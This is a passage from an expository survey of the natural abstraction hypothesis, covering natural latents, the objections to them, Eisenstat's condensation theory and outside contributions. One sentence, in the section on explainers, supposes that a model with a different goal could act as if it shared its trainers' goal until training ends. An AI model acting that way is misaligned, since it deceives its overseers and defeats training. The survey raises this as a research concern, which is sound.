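The same particles can also be described by their centre of mass and their separation. The centre of mass still indicates the side, but the separation does not, because it is the difference between the two jitters and has the same distribution on either side. If the jitters are normally distributed with the same spread, the two new variables are exactly independent, so the only natural latent over them is an empty one. Yet both descriptions contain all the information about the positions, and physicists use both.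 Cruder changes of variables also affect what is redundant. Merging the two positions into one variable leaves no second variable that also indicates the side, and adding a copy of every variable makes even the jitter redundant.

Wentworth answers that physics already divides the world into places. Recoding the variables within one place makes no difference, since a position in inches reveals the side as well as a position in centimetres does. Only variables that mix distant places, such as the centre of mass, cause trouble. This answer works well for two chunks of gas or two halves of a photograph, but less well for things that interact strongly, where an observer can have a good reason to use variables that mix places. For example, astronomers describe a pair of orbiting stars by their centre of mass and separation because this makes the equations much simpler.

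The translation theorem in *Natural Latents* assumes that the agents share a split. They need to share only one, so the assumption is weaker than it sounds, but it mostly sets the objection aside, because a concept is natural relative to a split and the paper doesn't show that different minds would choose the same one.

The size of the pieces matters too. One reader pointed out to Wentworth that you can't tell from a single atom of a dog whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. You can tell from larger chunks, but in a precisely engineered nanomachine, no small chunk might be enough to tell what the whole machine is doing. Wentworth agreed that redundancy in every piece is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. He would like one based on recognizing the dog from, say, a random 2% of its atoms. The obvious version fails because information can be scrambled so that any 2% of the variables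 together reveal it while no single variable reveals anything. Such schemes need variables with an enormous number of possible values, so limiting that number might make the condition work. He said he was still working on this.

### Different senses, limits and goals

Alfred Harwood, who later helped find the flaw in the August 2025 proof, challenged the hypothesis more directly in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). He argued that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike.

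His clearest case is a game on a six-by-six board of black and white pixels. The player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. One scoring rule gives a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can play perfectly from a list of separate instructions for all 36 pixels. A program that has to be short will instead sort the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half". Whether a player has these concepts therefore depends on how much memory it can use.

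Harwood then changed only the goal, keeping the board, the player's view of it and the memory limit the same. The new rule rewards white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the middle four-by-four square, so a short program now needs the concepts "edge" and "middle". These share no information with the old concepts. Each half of the board has eight of its 18 pixels in the middle square, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help in guessing whether it is in the middle.

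Harwood made the same kind of argument about senses, using a system that sees through a black-and-white camera and never forms the concept "blue". He expected defenders to explain away each case by adding a condition, until they were claiming that minds converge if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. He thought this came dangerously close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", on which minds converge if they are identical in every respect. He added that, when feeling combative, he would challenge anyone to name an abstraction, and he would then design a mind that lacked it.

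Wentworth answered in the comments and accepted only one of the four conditions outright, that the environments must be mostly the same. Senses can differ, but larger differences take more capable minds to overcome. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. Goals and constraints can differ too, as long as they reward fairly general abilities and the system acquires them. Weaker or more specialized agents use only some of the natural abstractions. Harwood asked whether it would be nearly impossible to model the world in any other way. Wentworth replied that it would be possible but would take far more computation. For instance, a system with exponentially large amounts of computing power could simulate everything at the quantum level.

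Wentworth had discussed the same problem in an earlier published conversation with someone who argued that natural abstractions depend on the observer. The other participant's example was an observer who cares only about the position of one gas particle. Wentworth said this observer should still track pressure, temperature and volume, because chaos makes everything else useless for predicting the particle's position much later. But he agreed that an observer with different sensors might have different natural summaries.

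Wentworth didn't think this would matter much for capable minds, because they often find out late what they need. He compared their situation to a game in which players learn the winning condition only near the end. Until then, they benefit from gathering resources and information and building general-purpose tools, whatever the condition is. A mind shaped by such problems learns many abstractions and gets good at picking up new ones. It also builds instruments, such as thermal cameras, to detect what its senses miss. The other participant found this reasonable but wanted a more quantitative argument, which Wentworth didn't provide.

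In the pixel game, by contrast, the rule never changes and the board starts out random, so presumably no pixel carries information about any other. Without that redundancy, the hypothesis makes no prediction about which concepts players will share. The game is therefore a poor counterexample, but it illustrates how freely goals can determine categories when the environment supplies no structure. A scoring rule could reward any of 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, black-and-white patterns, and a player's categories would have to follow whichever one it rewarded. Many of these patterns differ by a single pixel.

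Wentworth's reply also changes what we could expect if the hypothesis is true. Harwood mentioned the dance that honeybees use to tell one another where flowers are. People worked out what it means, but only after years of deliberate study. This supports claim 1c, that general-purpose minds can learn the same abstractions. It doesn't show that they use the same ones by default, as an alignment researcher hoping to find human concepts already inside an AI system would want.

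Charlie Steiner's *Take 5* gives another reason to doubt the default, a problem it calls "laziness". Once a neural network has learned one way to solve a problem, training doesn't push it to learn a second, because that wouldn't improve its score. If every cow in the training photographs stood on grass and every camel on sand, a network could tell them apart by background colour and never learn the shape of either animal. Training on more varied problems should help, which fits Wentworth's emphasis on generality, but nobody has shown how varied the problems need to be.

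### What would count against the hypothesis?

Harwood noticed that when he said in these discussions that many systems don't seem to converge on the same abstractions, the other person would agree, as if this were obvious, and move on to some other feature of the hypothesis without treating the lack of convergence as evidence against it. Yet according to the standard statements of the hypothesis, several of which he quoted, a wide variety of systems do converge. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, he asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis.

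He got several answers. One commenter would give up the hypothesis if different AI systems' representations of reality turned out not to converge. The same commenter thought it was true only under some restricted set of assumptions, and that the real question was how restricted. Another took it to mean that the shared environment explains more of the agreement between minds than their internal similarities do. A third thought Harwood had no case, because concepts such as the counting numbers, or "empty" and "full", are plainly natural and one example is enough. One example would refute Harwood's title, but it would establish very little of what Wentworth wants.

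Wentworth said that a lack of convergence among systems with different goals and constraints was "one of the most canonical things" that would falsify the hypothesis. But if two systems use different concepts, a defender can always say that one of them wasn't general enough. To rule out this defense, researchers would have to measure generality without looking at concepts, for example by testing systems on tasks unlike any they trained on. The hypothesis would then predict that systems with higher scores share more concepts, even if their goals are very different. If the overlap didn't rise with the scores, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

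Wentworth's other prediction, discreteness (claim 1b), applies to weak agents too. Suppose someone trained a thousand agents to manage gearboxes under slightly different goals. If most of them tracked speed or temperature, that would support the prediction. Concepts spread evenly over mixtures of the two would count against it, however general the agents were. This seems the better test, since no theorem supports discreteness.

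### The same information in an unusable form

Even agents that agree on variables, senses and goals could store the same information in codes that they can't read in each other. Lang, Jenner and Chan gave the example of a one-way permutation, a function that pairs every input with a different output but that nobody can feasibly reverse.

A small version uses the powers of 2, keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

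| Alice's number, x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's number, 2ˣ mod 11 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Every number from 1 to 10 appears exactly once in the bottom row, so each agent's number determines the other's. The table has only ten entries, so anyone can read it backwards. If a suitable 600-digit prime replaces 11, Alice can still compute Bob's number in a fraction of a second, but no published method would let Bob recover hers on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

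The entropy of each number given the other is still zero. If Alice's number is a natural latent, so is Bob's, and they count as the same latent under the translation theorem. *Natural Latents* therefore claims only that translation is possible "in principle". Bob could know exactly what Alice's word refers to and still be unable to calculate its value.

Wentworth agreed that his results don't cover how minds encode abstractions. His best reason for optimism is still that evolution and machine learning favour robust solutions. A one-way code is extremely fragile, because a slight change to the input completely changes the output. Researchers have also translated easily between text encoders, which suggests that trained networks don't scramble their concepts this badly.

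The danger also depends on how much information the concept contains. The temperature of a few cubic centimetres of air contains about 30 bits, so even a scrambled version has only about a billion possible values, and Alice could tabulate them all. The danger is greater for concepts that take thousands of bits to specify, which probably include human values. A theorem that covered these would have to limit the computation needed for the translation as well as the entropy. A version of information theory already takes computational limits into account, but Lang, Jenner and Chan thought that adapting the results might require important changes.

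### Does physics choose the concepts?

An argument published in 2026 challenges the most common example of the hypothesis, a gas. Wentworth holds that a few numbers summarize a gas for any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligent. To calculate a gas's entropy, physicists count the microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. Because positions and velocities vary continuously, physicists must group them into cells before counting, which is called coarse-graining. The laws of motion don't determine how large the cells should be or which large-scale features should count as "the same", and the exact, fine-grained entropy never increases. So observers with different interests or instruments could group the arrangements differently and arrive at different concepts.

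The size of the cells doesn't affect the differences in entropy between states, because halving the cells' width in every direction of position and momentum adds six bits per particle to the entropy of every state. The theory of natural latents uses the information that one part of the gas carries about another, rather than the entropy of the gas. As the cells shrink, this information approaches a value that doesn't depend on how the cells were drawn.

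The choice of features is a more serious matter. Wentworth thinks observers have little choice, because no instrument is infinitely precise and chaos quickly magnifies any error. If the uncertainty about the molecules doubles every nanosecond, an instrument a million times more precise gives only 20 more nanoseconds of useful prediction. A second later, observers with either instrument are left with the same few numbers. The summary does strictly depend on the observer, but too weakly to matter.

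How far ahead the observer wants to predict matters much more. In a well-insulated flask, the details of molecular motion become useless almost at once, warm spots fade within minutes, and the total energy lasts for hours. Someone who checks the flask every second should therefore keep track of warm spots, while someone who checks every half hour can ignore them. *Natural Latents* includes a general version of this example for a process that runs for T steps. If part of the state almost certainly survives all T steps and the rest gets thoroughly mixed, the surviving part should be an approximate natural latent between the start and the end. The observer chooses T, but most choices give the same latent when there is a wide gap between the fast changes and the slow ones. For the weather, which changes on every timescale from seconds to decades, different choices could give quite different latents.

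Another part of the 2026 argument is that temperature has no single microscopic meaning. In a gas of molecules, it is related to the average energy of motion, but a gas of photons has a temperature too. This is less of a problem for natural latents than for traditional accounts of how one theory reduces to another. One can work out the temperature of a hot oven from the air or from the glow of the walls, using completely different calculations. The redundancy condition explicitly allows this, because the functions f1 and f2 can differ.

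Another part of the argument is that physical theories at different scales don't fit together smoothly. One example is the pattern of bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. Treating light as rays predicts infinite brightness at those lines, and treating it as waves gives the right pattern only with special approximations that use parts of the ray theory. This is a reason to doubt that one set of concepts works at every scale, but it doesn't show that two observers of the same pool, interested in the same patterns, would need different concepts.

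### One set of concepts or many useful ones

Much of the disagreement is about whether natural abstractions are supposed to be unique or merely useful. If they are unique, every sufficiently capable mind has to use the same set. Several different sets might all compress the world well if abstractions are merely useful, and minds could agree because they have similar needs. *Reality and Practice* (2026) takes the second view of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It accepts that networks are converging, but argues that the mathematics compares only how representations relate items to one another. The same mathematics would therefore apply if categories were useful compressions, an idea the paper draws from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy.

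The theorems about natural latents support uniqueness only where a natural latent exists. Where none exists, one agent may reasonably keep enough information to explain all the correlations between observables, while another keeps only the information that every observable reveals. Wentworth concedes that agents won't share all their abstractions, and compares them to readers taking different books from a shelf whose contents the environment determines.

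Steiner worried that there are too many natural abstractions that are nearly the same. This matters most for human values. A model of people could contain what they want, what they say they want, and what they would approve of if asked. All three are useful for predicting behaviour, so all three might be natural abstractions. A reader of Wentworth's posts similarly suggested that "good" and "seems good but is actually bad" could both be natural abstractions.

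*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural the more strongly learning algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently favour it, so researchers might look for the most natural candidate. This helps only if one candidate is much more natural than the others. If naturalness declines gradually from each concept to its neighbours, a ranking still leaves many candidates that are almost equally natural. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* raised the same issue, suggesting that the strong form of the hypothesis requires sharp jumps in the resources different abstractions need.

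Ten well-chosen yes-or-no examples are enough to pick one concept out of about a thousand, so having many candidates isn't necessarily a problem. But the candidates have to differ on those examples, and someone has to label the examples correctly. "Good" and "seems good to people" differ exactly when people are fooled, and in those cases human labels point to the wrong concept.

### What the objections leave standing

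| Objection | What it defeats | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of variables | A system has the same natural abstractions however one divides it | Agents that share a division can share natural latents |
| Senses and goals | Minds in the same world use the same concepts by default | Capable, general minds can learn one another's concepts |
| One-way permutation | Minds with the same information can always translate in practice | Minds keep the same information, and ordinary training may keep it readable |
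| Coarse-graining | Physics fixes one set of concepts for every scale and purpose | Observers interested in similar scales get nearly the same summaries, if fast and slow changes are well separated |
| Too many candidates | Knowing that a concept is natural is enough to find it in a model | Concepts come from a limited list, and people still have to choose among similar ones |

The universality hypothesis is therefore most defensible as a claim about capable minds that observe the same things at similar scales. This is still a substantial claim, and it would be enough for many purposes because people and the AI systems they build mostly deal with the same things. But "a limited list" in the last row assumes discreteness. Wentworth relies on the same assumption when he says the hypothesis makes non-trivial predictions about weak agents, and none of the replies gives an independent reason to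 believe that assumption.

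## Condensation: a second theory of shared concepts

Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, sometimes explains why a mind would keep a gear's speed and temperature as two separate concepts, when two mixtures of them would carry the same information. None of the theorems about natural latents explains this. Eisenstat presented the theory in a long mathematical paper, *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, at the ODYSSEY 2025 conference. That November, Abram Demski explained it for a wider audience in *Condensation*, using the picture of an information desk.

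Visitors to the desk ask all their questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The clerk can follow any instructions instantly, so the only thing to minimize is the amount of text fetched. If questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both require differential equations, the equations belong in a third notebook tagged with both subjects. If each subject notebook had its own copy, the clerk would fetch the equations twice for a visitor who asked about both. Putting everything in one notebook would make the clerk fetch the population dynamics even for a visitor who asked only about fluids.

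The only goal of ordinary compression is to make the whole collection as short as possible. You usually have to unpack a compressed file before you can look anything up in it, and the theory of compression includes no penalty for this.

### How the score works

The theory starts with "given variables" X1 to Xn, which correspond to the answers visitors may ask for. Demski explains that Eisenstat avoids calling them observables partly because they can also be concepts that a mind already has. Each set A of givens has a latent Y_A, which corresponds to the notebook tagged with exactly those givens and, in Eisenstat's term, "contributes" to them. The latents that contribute to a given must together determine it completely. Most possible notebooks are normally empty.

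If a visitor asks about a set B of givens, the simple score is the total entropy of every latent that contributes to anything in B. This is often too pessimistic. Whenever the clerk fetches a specialised notebook, the more general notebooks above it come too, so the specialised one need not repeat what they contain. The conditioned score takes this into account:

S(B) = Σ H(Y_A | every Y_C whose tags include all of A's and more),

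where the sum covers every set A that overlaps B. The score can't be lower than H(X_B), the entropy of the answers, because the notebooks determine the answers. In a perfect condensation the two are equal for every possible B.

Jan Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) uses an example with three words, but two are enough to show how the score works. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. A second flip determines the first word, which is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. A third flip determines the second word in the same way. The topic and the two words together therefore contain three bits of information.

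| Contents of the notebooks | Cost of word 1 | Cost of word 2 | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in its own notebook | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Everything in one notebook | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Topic in a shared notebook, the other two coins in separate ones | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

Storing everything in one notebook is perfect compression, because three coin tosses can't be recorded in fewer than three bits, but only the third arrangement is a perfect condensation. Perfect condensation also requires the right tags. Suppose there were a third word on the same topic, and the topic notebook were tagged with words 2 and 3 only. The notebook for word 1 would need its own copy of the topic, and answering a question about words 1 and 2 would then mean reading four bits instead of three.

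### When two condensations must agree

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same givens, assign them the same joint probabilities, and each have a perfect condensation. Eisenstat proved that for any set A, Alice's latent for A and all her latents above it together determine Bob's latent for A and all his latents above it, and vice versa.

The words "and all the latents above it" matter because the agents' narrower concepts may correspond only in context. In the example with two words, Alice's notebook for word 1 might record whether the word is the first or second of its topic in alphabetical order, which groups "cat" with "hammer" and "dog" with "saw". Bob's might group "cat" with "saw" and "dog" with "hammer". Both arrangements are perfect condensations, yet Alice's entry on its own gives no information about Bob's. The agents must agree about the topic, and given the topic, each entry determines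 the other. A researcher who found Bob's entry in a network without the topic might wrongly conclude that Alice had nothing like it.

A condensation is perfect if and only if every latent can be recovered from any single given it contributes to, and the latents depend on one another only through the latents above them. These conditions are close to redundancy and mediation, applied at every level of a hierarchy.

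Real condensations are never perfect, so Eisenstat's main result, the "objectivity theorem", is about approximate ones. Let Y be the part of Alice's model that we want to find in Bob's, such as one of her latents and everything above it. The argument removes Bob's irrelevant latents step by step:

1. Choose a group S1 of givens from which Y can be recovered. Bob's latents that contribute to S1 determine those givens, so they nearly determine Y.
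2. Choose another group, S2, that does the same. Bob's latents for S2 also nearly determine Y.
3. Given the latents that the two collections have in common, the rest of one collection is nearly independent of the rest of the other. Since both determine Y, the common latents must nearly determine it by themselves.
4. Repeat with more groups until only the relevant latents are left.

With m groups, the bound is

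H(Y | Bob's remaining latents) ≤ Σ H(Y | X_Sk) + Σ I_k.

The first sum has m terms, which measure how well each group of givens reveals Y. The second has m − 1 terms, one for each time the argument combines two collections. I_k is the information that the two collections share beyond what their common latents explain. Errors in the first sum come from Alice's model and errors in the second from Bob's. If every conditioned score for both agents is within ε bits of the minimum, every term is at most ε, so the total is at most (2m − 1)ε. A concept that contributes to many givens may need many groups, and more groups weaken the guarantee.

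### How it compares with natural latents

With only two givens, the two theories are practically the same. If all the conditioned scores are within ε bits of the minimum, either given determines the shared latent to within ε bits, and the givens share at most ε bits of information once the latent is known. The shared latent is therefore a deterministic natural latent. Conversely, a deterministic natural latent with mediation and redundancy errors of at most ε can go in the shared notebook, with a copy of each given in that given's own notebook. Every conditioned score is then within 2ε of the minimum. The bounds on agreement also match, since (2m − 1)ε is 3ε with two groups, and the translation theorem's εmed + 2εred is also 3ε when both errors are ε.

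The theories give different results when some things are shared more widely than others. Suppose two tachometers measure a gear's speed and two thermometers measure its temperature. Speed and temperature are independent, and each has eight equally likely values, or three bits. A natural latent over all four readings would have to be recoverable from each of them. A reading of one quantity gives no information about the other, so only an empty latent qualifies. An empty latent doesn't explain why the two tachometers agree, so no natural latent exists. The looser 2023 definition, which requires only that the latent be recoverable from any three of the four readings, does accept a latent here, but that latent combines speed and temperature into a single variable.

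A perfect condensation has one latent for speed, which contributes to the tachometers, and another for temperature, which contributes to the thermometers. An agent that used two mixtures of speed and temperature would have to tag both mixtures with all four instruments. It would then need six bits instead of three to answer a question about one tachometer.

This is real progress on discreteness. Demski writes that compression creates density, while condensation "forms discrete droplets". One could also find the speed by looking for a natural latent over the tachometers alone, but one would first have to know which instruments to group together. The condensation score determines the grouping automatically.

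However, the result depends on the givens. If all four instruments displayed both speed and temperature, both agents would need six bits to answer any question, and the two pairs of numbers would count as the same latent under the theory. People who measure gears do have separate instruments for speed and temperature, but perhaps only because they already had the two concepts. Demski similarly says that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. Condensation therefore doesn't resolve the objection that abstractions depend on the choice of variables.

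Condensation also requires more of an agent than the theory of natural latents. Alice can look for a natural latent between two chunks of gas and ignore the rest of her model. A condensation has to organise everything, including noise that affects only one given, and rebuild every given exactly. In return, it guarantees that the agents' narrower concepts match, but only in context.

The two theories share some weaknesses. Like *Natural Latents*, the objectivity theorem assumes that the agents make identical predictions. The counterexample with the million-bit channel also applies to condensation, because each agent's natural latent there can be turned into a nearly perfect condensation. The theorem also measures agreement by entropy, so it allows one agent's concepts to be a hopelessly scrambled version of the other's.

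Wentworth and Lorell start by requiring mediation and redundancy, whereas Eisenstat derives similar conditions from minimizing the information needed to answer questions. Their philosophical aims also differ. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather explain what agents have in common without assuming this. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference so far, since it gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents, apart from relabelling.

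### When no condensation is perfect

Some sets of givens don't have even an approximately perfect condensation. Demski attributes this to "interaction information", which can be negative, but doesn't give the details. The problem can arise with only three binary variables, such as the positions of two switches and the state of a hallway lamp that is on when the switches are in different positions. If each switch is independently equally likely to be up or down, any two of the variables are independent, but together they determine the third.

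In a perfect condensation, a shared notebook would have to be recoverable from either of two independent variables, so it would be empty. That leaves three separate notebooks of one bit each, and answering a question about all three variables requires reading three bits, although the answers contain only two bits of information. One could instead tag the first switch's notebook with "first switch" and "lamp", and the second switch's with "second switch" and "lamp". A question about all three variables then requires reading only two bits, but a question about the lamp alone also requires two instead of one.

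When a perfect condensation exists, it is best for every question, so it doesn't matter how often visitors ask each one. The hallway has no perfect condensation, so the best choice depends on which questions are common. Three separate notebooks are better if the desk often gets questions about the lamp alone, and two are better if it usually gets questions about everything. Two agents could therefore understand the hallway equally well and have good reason to organise their knowledge differently.

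The hidden coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time causes a different problem. Suppose the givens are ten separate tosses. If a shared notebook records the coin's bias, answering a question about all ten tosses takes about 5.7 bits, within 0.003 bits of the minimum. But a question about a single toss takes 1.47 bits instead of 1, because the clerk has to fetch a whole bit about the coin to explain one toss. Storing the tosses separately fixes this, but then a question about all ten takes 10 bits.

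The fault seems to lie in the scoring, since "which coin it is" is plainly the right thing to know about the tosses. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat proposes a looser standard, "almost perfect condensation". It limits the number of latents and keeps the condition that they depend on one another only through the latents above them. The main change is that a single given no longer has to reveal a latent, as long as any sufficiently large group of the givens that latent contributes to does, as ten tosses do for the hidden coin.

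Eisenstat's example uses a set of biased dice. Every observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice, and each die contributes to many observations. With suitable numbers of dice and observations, the biases of the dice, plus some noise for each observation, form an almost perfect condensation. Eisenstat calls the example artificial and would like better ones.

Two almost perfect condensations correspond more closely when both are "well-separated", meaning roughly that any two latents contribute to clearly different sets of givens. Their latents should then match one to one. If neither is well-separated, each latent is still determined by a small set of the other agent's latents. Eisenstat describes these results informally, without a full theorem statement or proof.

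Many familiar concepts may not be well-separated. In a picture of a tree, one latent might give the tree's overall position and shape, and smaller latents might describe the branches. If the branches are large, someone who hasn't looked at a particular branch won't know the tree's shape very well, so the theory can't cleanly separate information about the branch from information about the tree.

A random walk shows what agreement might look like in such cases. Someone takes 1,000 steps, each at random to the left or right. Alice summarises the walk by the position after step 500, then the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Bob does the same but starts with step 450 and chooses different steps after that. Both arrangements satisfy the independence condition exactly, because once you know where the walker was at some step, the earlier part of the walk doesn't help predict the later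 part. The two sets of positions don't match one to one, but a few of Bob's predict each of Alice's fairly well, as long as some of Bob's are on a slightly finer scale.

Eisenstat asks whether this is the best possible result and whether something like it holds for an Ising model near its critical temperature, where large patches of aligned magnets contain smaller patches of the same shapes, and so on. If no better result is possible, discreteness fails for systems with structure on every scale. Agents could still translate their concepts, but neither agent's list would be the correct one.

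Eisenstat also asked how the new standard relates to the original score. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) answers most of this. The difference between the conditioned score and its minimum is exactly the sum of two parts, neither of which can be negative:

- the dependence among the fetched latents that the latents above them don't explain, measured as a KL divergence;
- the entropy that remains in the fetched latents when the answers are known.

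Low scores therefore imply the independence condition and the condition about recovering latents, but not the limit on the number of latents. The converse fails without a stronger assumption about how few givens reveal each latent. For example, ten tosses are enough to identify the hidden coin, but the second part of the difference is still 0.47 bits for a question about one toss.

### Is it a good model of thinking?

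Demski is enthusiastic about condensation as mathematics but doubts that it is a very good model of cognition. His main complaint is that it ignores how much computation is needed, which is a serious omission in a theory about how minds organise knowledge. The clerk can do unlimited work, but a brain or a computer often stores a result because working it out again would be slow. It might therefore keep duplicates that condensation counts as waste.

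Demski also finds the rules for fetching notebooks artificial. Visitors have to ask several questions at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. These assumptions are hard to justify except by their results. One could treat a set of questions as a single, more complicated question and have the clerk follow a general instruction book. But then the theory becomes trivial, because the most efficient approach is to store a separate compressed answer to every possible question and fetch only the one needed.

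Demski suggested fixing this by penalizing storage as well as fetching. Compressing everything together is best if only storage matters, and storing every answer separately is best if only fetching matters. With some weighting between these extremes, shared concepts might save enough space to be worth having. Demski thought this could lead to a theory of abstraction somewhat like condensation, but did not develop one.

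In the comments, a reader worried that different kinds of AI system have no common way of organising data. Demski replied that the theorem is some evidence that they do, because it proves agreement under some conditions. The reader remained pessimistic about mathematical theories of alignment, partly because they tend to leave out important things such as how much computation is needed.

Another difficulty arises when researchers replace random variables with strings of text and measure the length of the notebooks. Jeremy Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a main program that can look up other strings in a list. For a picture of two red squares on a black background, the list would ideally include one string for the general idea of a red square and one for each particular square. A question's score is the total length of the strings the program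 needs to answer it. Questions about the whole square or the whole picture score well, but a question about one red pixel scores badly because it needs as many strings as a question about the whole square.

This version fails for a string of random bits in which 70% are ones. Each bit contains only 0.88 bits of information, so 1,000 of them can be compressed to about 881. But a separate notebook for each bit can't be shorter than one bit, so the notebooks take up 1,000 bits in total, and knowing that 70% are ones saves no space. Grouping the bits would save space, but answering a question about a single bit would then require reading its whole group. Gillen reports that Eisenstat has an unpublished solution, in which the main program assigns probabilities to the other strings and a string's score depends on its probability instead of its length.

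Demski hoped researchers could use condensation to find concepts inside neural networks by treating a network's internal activity as the givens. Kirchner tried something related, using the words of a text as the givens and taking candidate latents from the network. As far as Kirchner knew, nobody had computed the score before. The candidates came from sparse autoencoders, which learn features that are rarely active; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activity varies most; and random directions, as a control. Kirchner tagged each candidate with the word positions it correlated with.

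On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the score of the true concepts, well ahead of PCA and the random directions. The order was the same on the opening words of children's stories, though the gaps were smaller. PCA did best when the model had to recognise that a word from earlier in the prompt had appeared again. The concept in that task was the identity of the repeated word, out of 50 possible words, and the autoencoder had split it into separate features for individual words. On random web passages, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner suspected that word positions were the wrong givens for such text, because the third word of a random passage isn't tied to any particular topic or role.

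These results show that the score can distinguish good summaries from bad ones in simple cases, but they don't show that different networks learn the same concepts. Kirchner acknowledged that this was the biggest gap and suggested a fairly simple test: train two autoencoders from different random starting points and check whether their concepts correspond as closely as the theorem predicts.

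## Who outside the originators built on the work

Kirchner had written about natural abstractions well before Eisenstat presented condensation. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Jenner and Chan quote Kirchner's short overview of the evidence from neuroscience. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have nerve cells that respond to edges or bars at one particular angle, although flies and vertebrates have evolved separately for more than 500 million years. These cells form a pinwheel pattern across the visual cortex in only some animals. Kirchner concluded that species share broad principles but differ in how their brains carry them out. Flies and monkeys have little in common except the world they see, so this similarity is better evidence for universality than similarities among people. However, it only concerns edges, which are a much simpler concept than trees.

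### Explaining it

*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* was the longest explainer when Lang, Jenner and Chan surveyed the field in March 2023. It came out of MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and its author worked with Evan Hubinger rather than Wentworth.

The explainer follows Wentworth's three sub-claims but adds several complications. One is that natural abstractions could make deception more likely. If what the trainers want is a natural abstraction, a model is more likely to learn to pursue it. But a model that has learned a different goal will also find it easier to work out what the trainers want, and to act as if it shares their goal until training ends.

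The explainer also discusses differences between cultures. Polynesian sailors, for example, navigated with concepts so unlike modern ones that today's sailors would struggle to follow them. Human minds are presumably much more alike than a human mind and an AI system, so such differences are a problem for a strong form of the hypothesis. The explainer answers that all navigators may choose from the same limited set of concepts, with their tools and goals determining which ones they use. A commenter liked the piece but noted that it mostly answered objections and gave few positive reasons to believe the hypothesis.

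Filan's 2022 interview on AXRP was another introduction. By 2023 there was also a sequence of posts called *Hebbian Natural Abstractions*, which Lang, Jenner and Chan describe as an attempt to motivate the hypothesis from computational neuroscience. In Hebbian learning, connections between neurons that are active together get stronger. A neuron that learns this way tends to respond to patterns that many of its inputs share, which is reminiscent of redundancy.

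### Checking and correcting it

Outsiders have probably contributed most by finding gaps and mistakes. Jenner wrote most of the 2023 breakdown and worked out its list of subclaims, while Lang and Chan supplied the formal proofs. Soares complained in *A Rough and Incomplete Review of Some of John Wentworth's Research* that Wentworth had oversold his results, even though Wentworth had warned him that the mathematics was only suggestive. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, complained that the programme doesn't address the most important obstacles to alignment.

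Later corrections each addressed a single result. Gillen and Harwood showed that the August 2025 proof was flawed, and Pochuev and an earlier commenter found counterexamples to the conjecture about maximal redundant latents. Wentworth and Lorell had offered up to $1,500 in bounties on the two conjectures. The money seems to have been well spent, since it attracted people willing to read the arguments closely.

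Chan also tested universality directly in 2023, when he, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda trained small networks to combine pairs of operations, such as two rotations of a shape, into one. The networks learned different representations, and learned them in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the same data in the same sequence. This counts against the strongest versions of universality, although the task was pure algebra and had none of the noise that is supposed to make some concepts more natural than others.

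### Extending it

The earliest mathematical work by an outsider came within months of Wentworth's project announcement. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Millidge (2021) returned to Wentworth's original idea that an abstraction is a summary for answering a set of queries, and added a way to score the summary. The score, which Millidge calls the abstraction's "leakiness", is the KL divergence between the true answers to the queries and the answers given by the highest-entropy distribution consistent with the summary.

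Suppose a loaded die lands only on 1 or 6, equally often, and the summary is its average, 3.5. The highest-entropy distribution with that average is that of a fair die. For the query "is the number above 3?", both dice give "yes" half the time, so the leakiness is zero. For the query "is it a 1 or a 6?", the loaded die always gives "yes", but the fair die does so only a third of the time, so the leakiness is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

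One could in principle train a program to find the summary that leaks least. Millidge expected the highest-entropy distribution to be hard to compute in many cases, and left open whether the method would find recognizable abstractions. If the only query is to reproduce all the data, the method reduces to maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a statistical model.

Millidge also asked why some summaries answer many different queries, and proposed that noise destroys everything except a few conserved quantities. This is close to the maximum entropy argument Wentworth published the following year. For example, sums of many random quantities tend towards a normal distribution, which two numbers describe completely. Millidge acknowledged a "substantial intellectual debt" to Wentworth's posts. But for the section on why good abstractions exist, the part most like the natural abstraction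 hypothesis, Millidge mainly credited S. A. Frank's papers on how common probability distributions arise.

More recent extensions use natural latents themselves. The post *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* gives a formula for the smallest possible error when the observables are normally distributed. As a check, a program tried many random latents and found none with a smaller error than the formula gives. Another reader of the natural latents posts suggested adding each latent to the list of variables and searching again, so that later latents could be functions of earlier ones. This would build a hierarchy of concepts and might suit agents whose observations only partly overlap.

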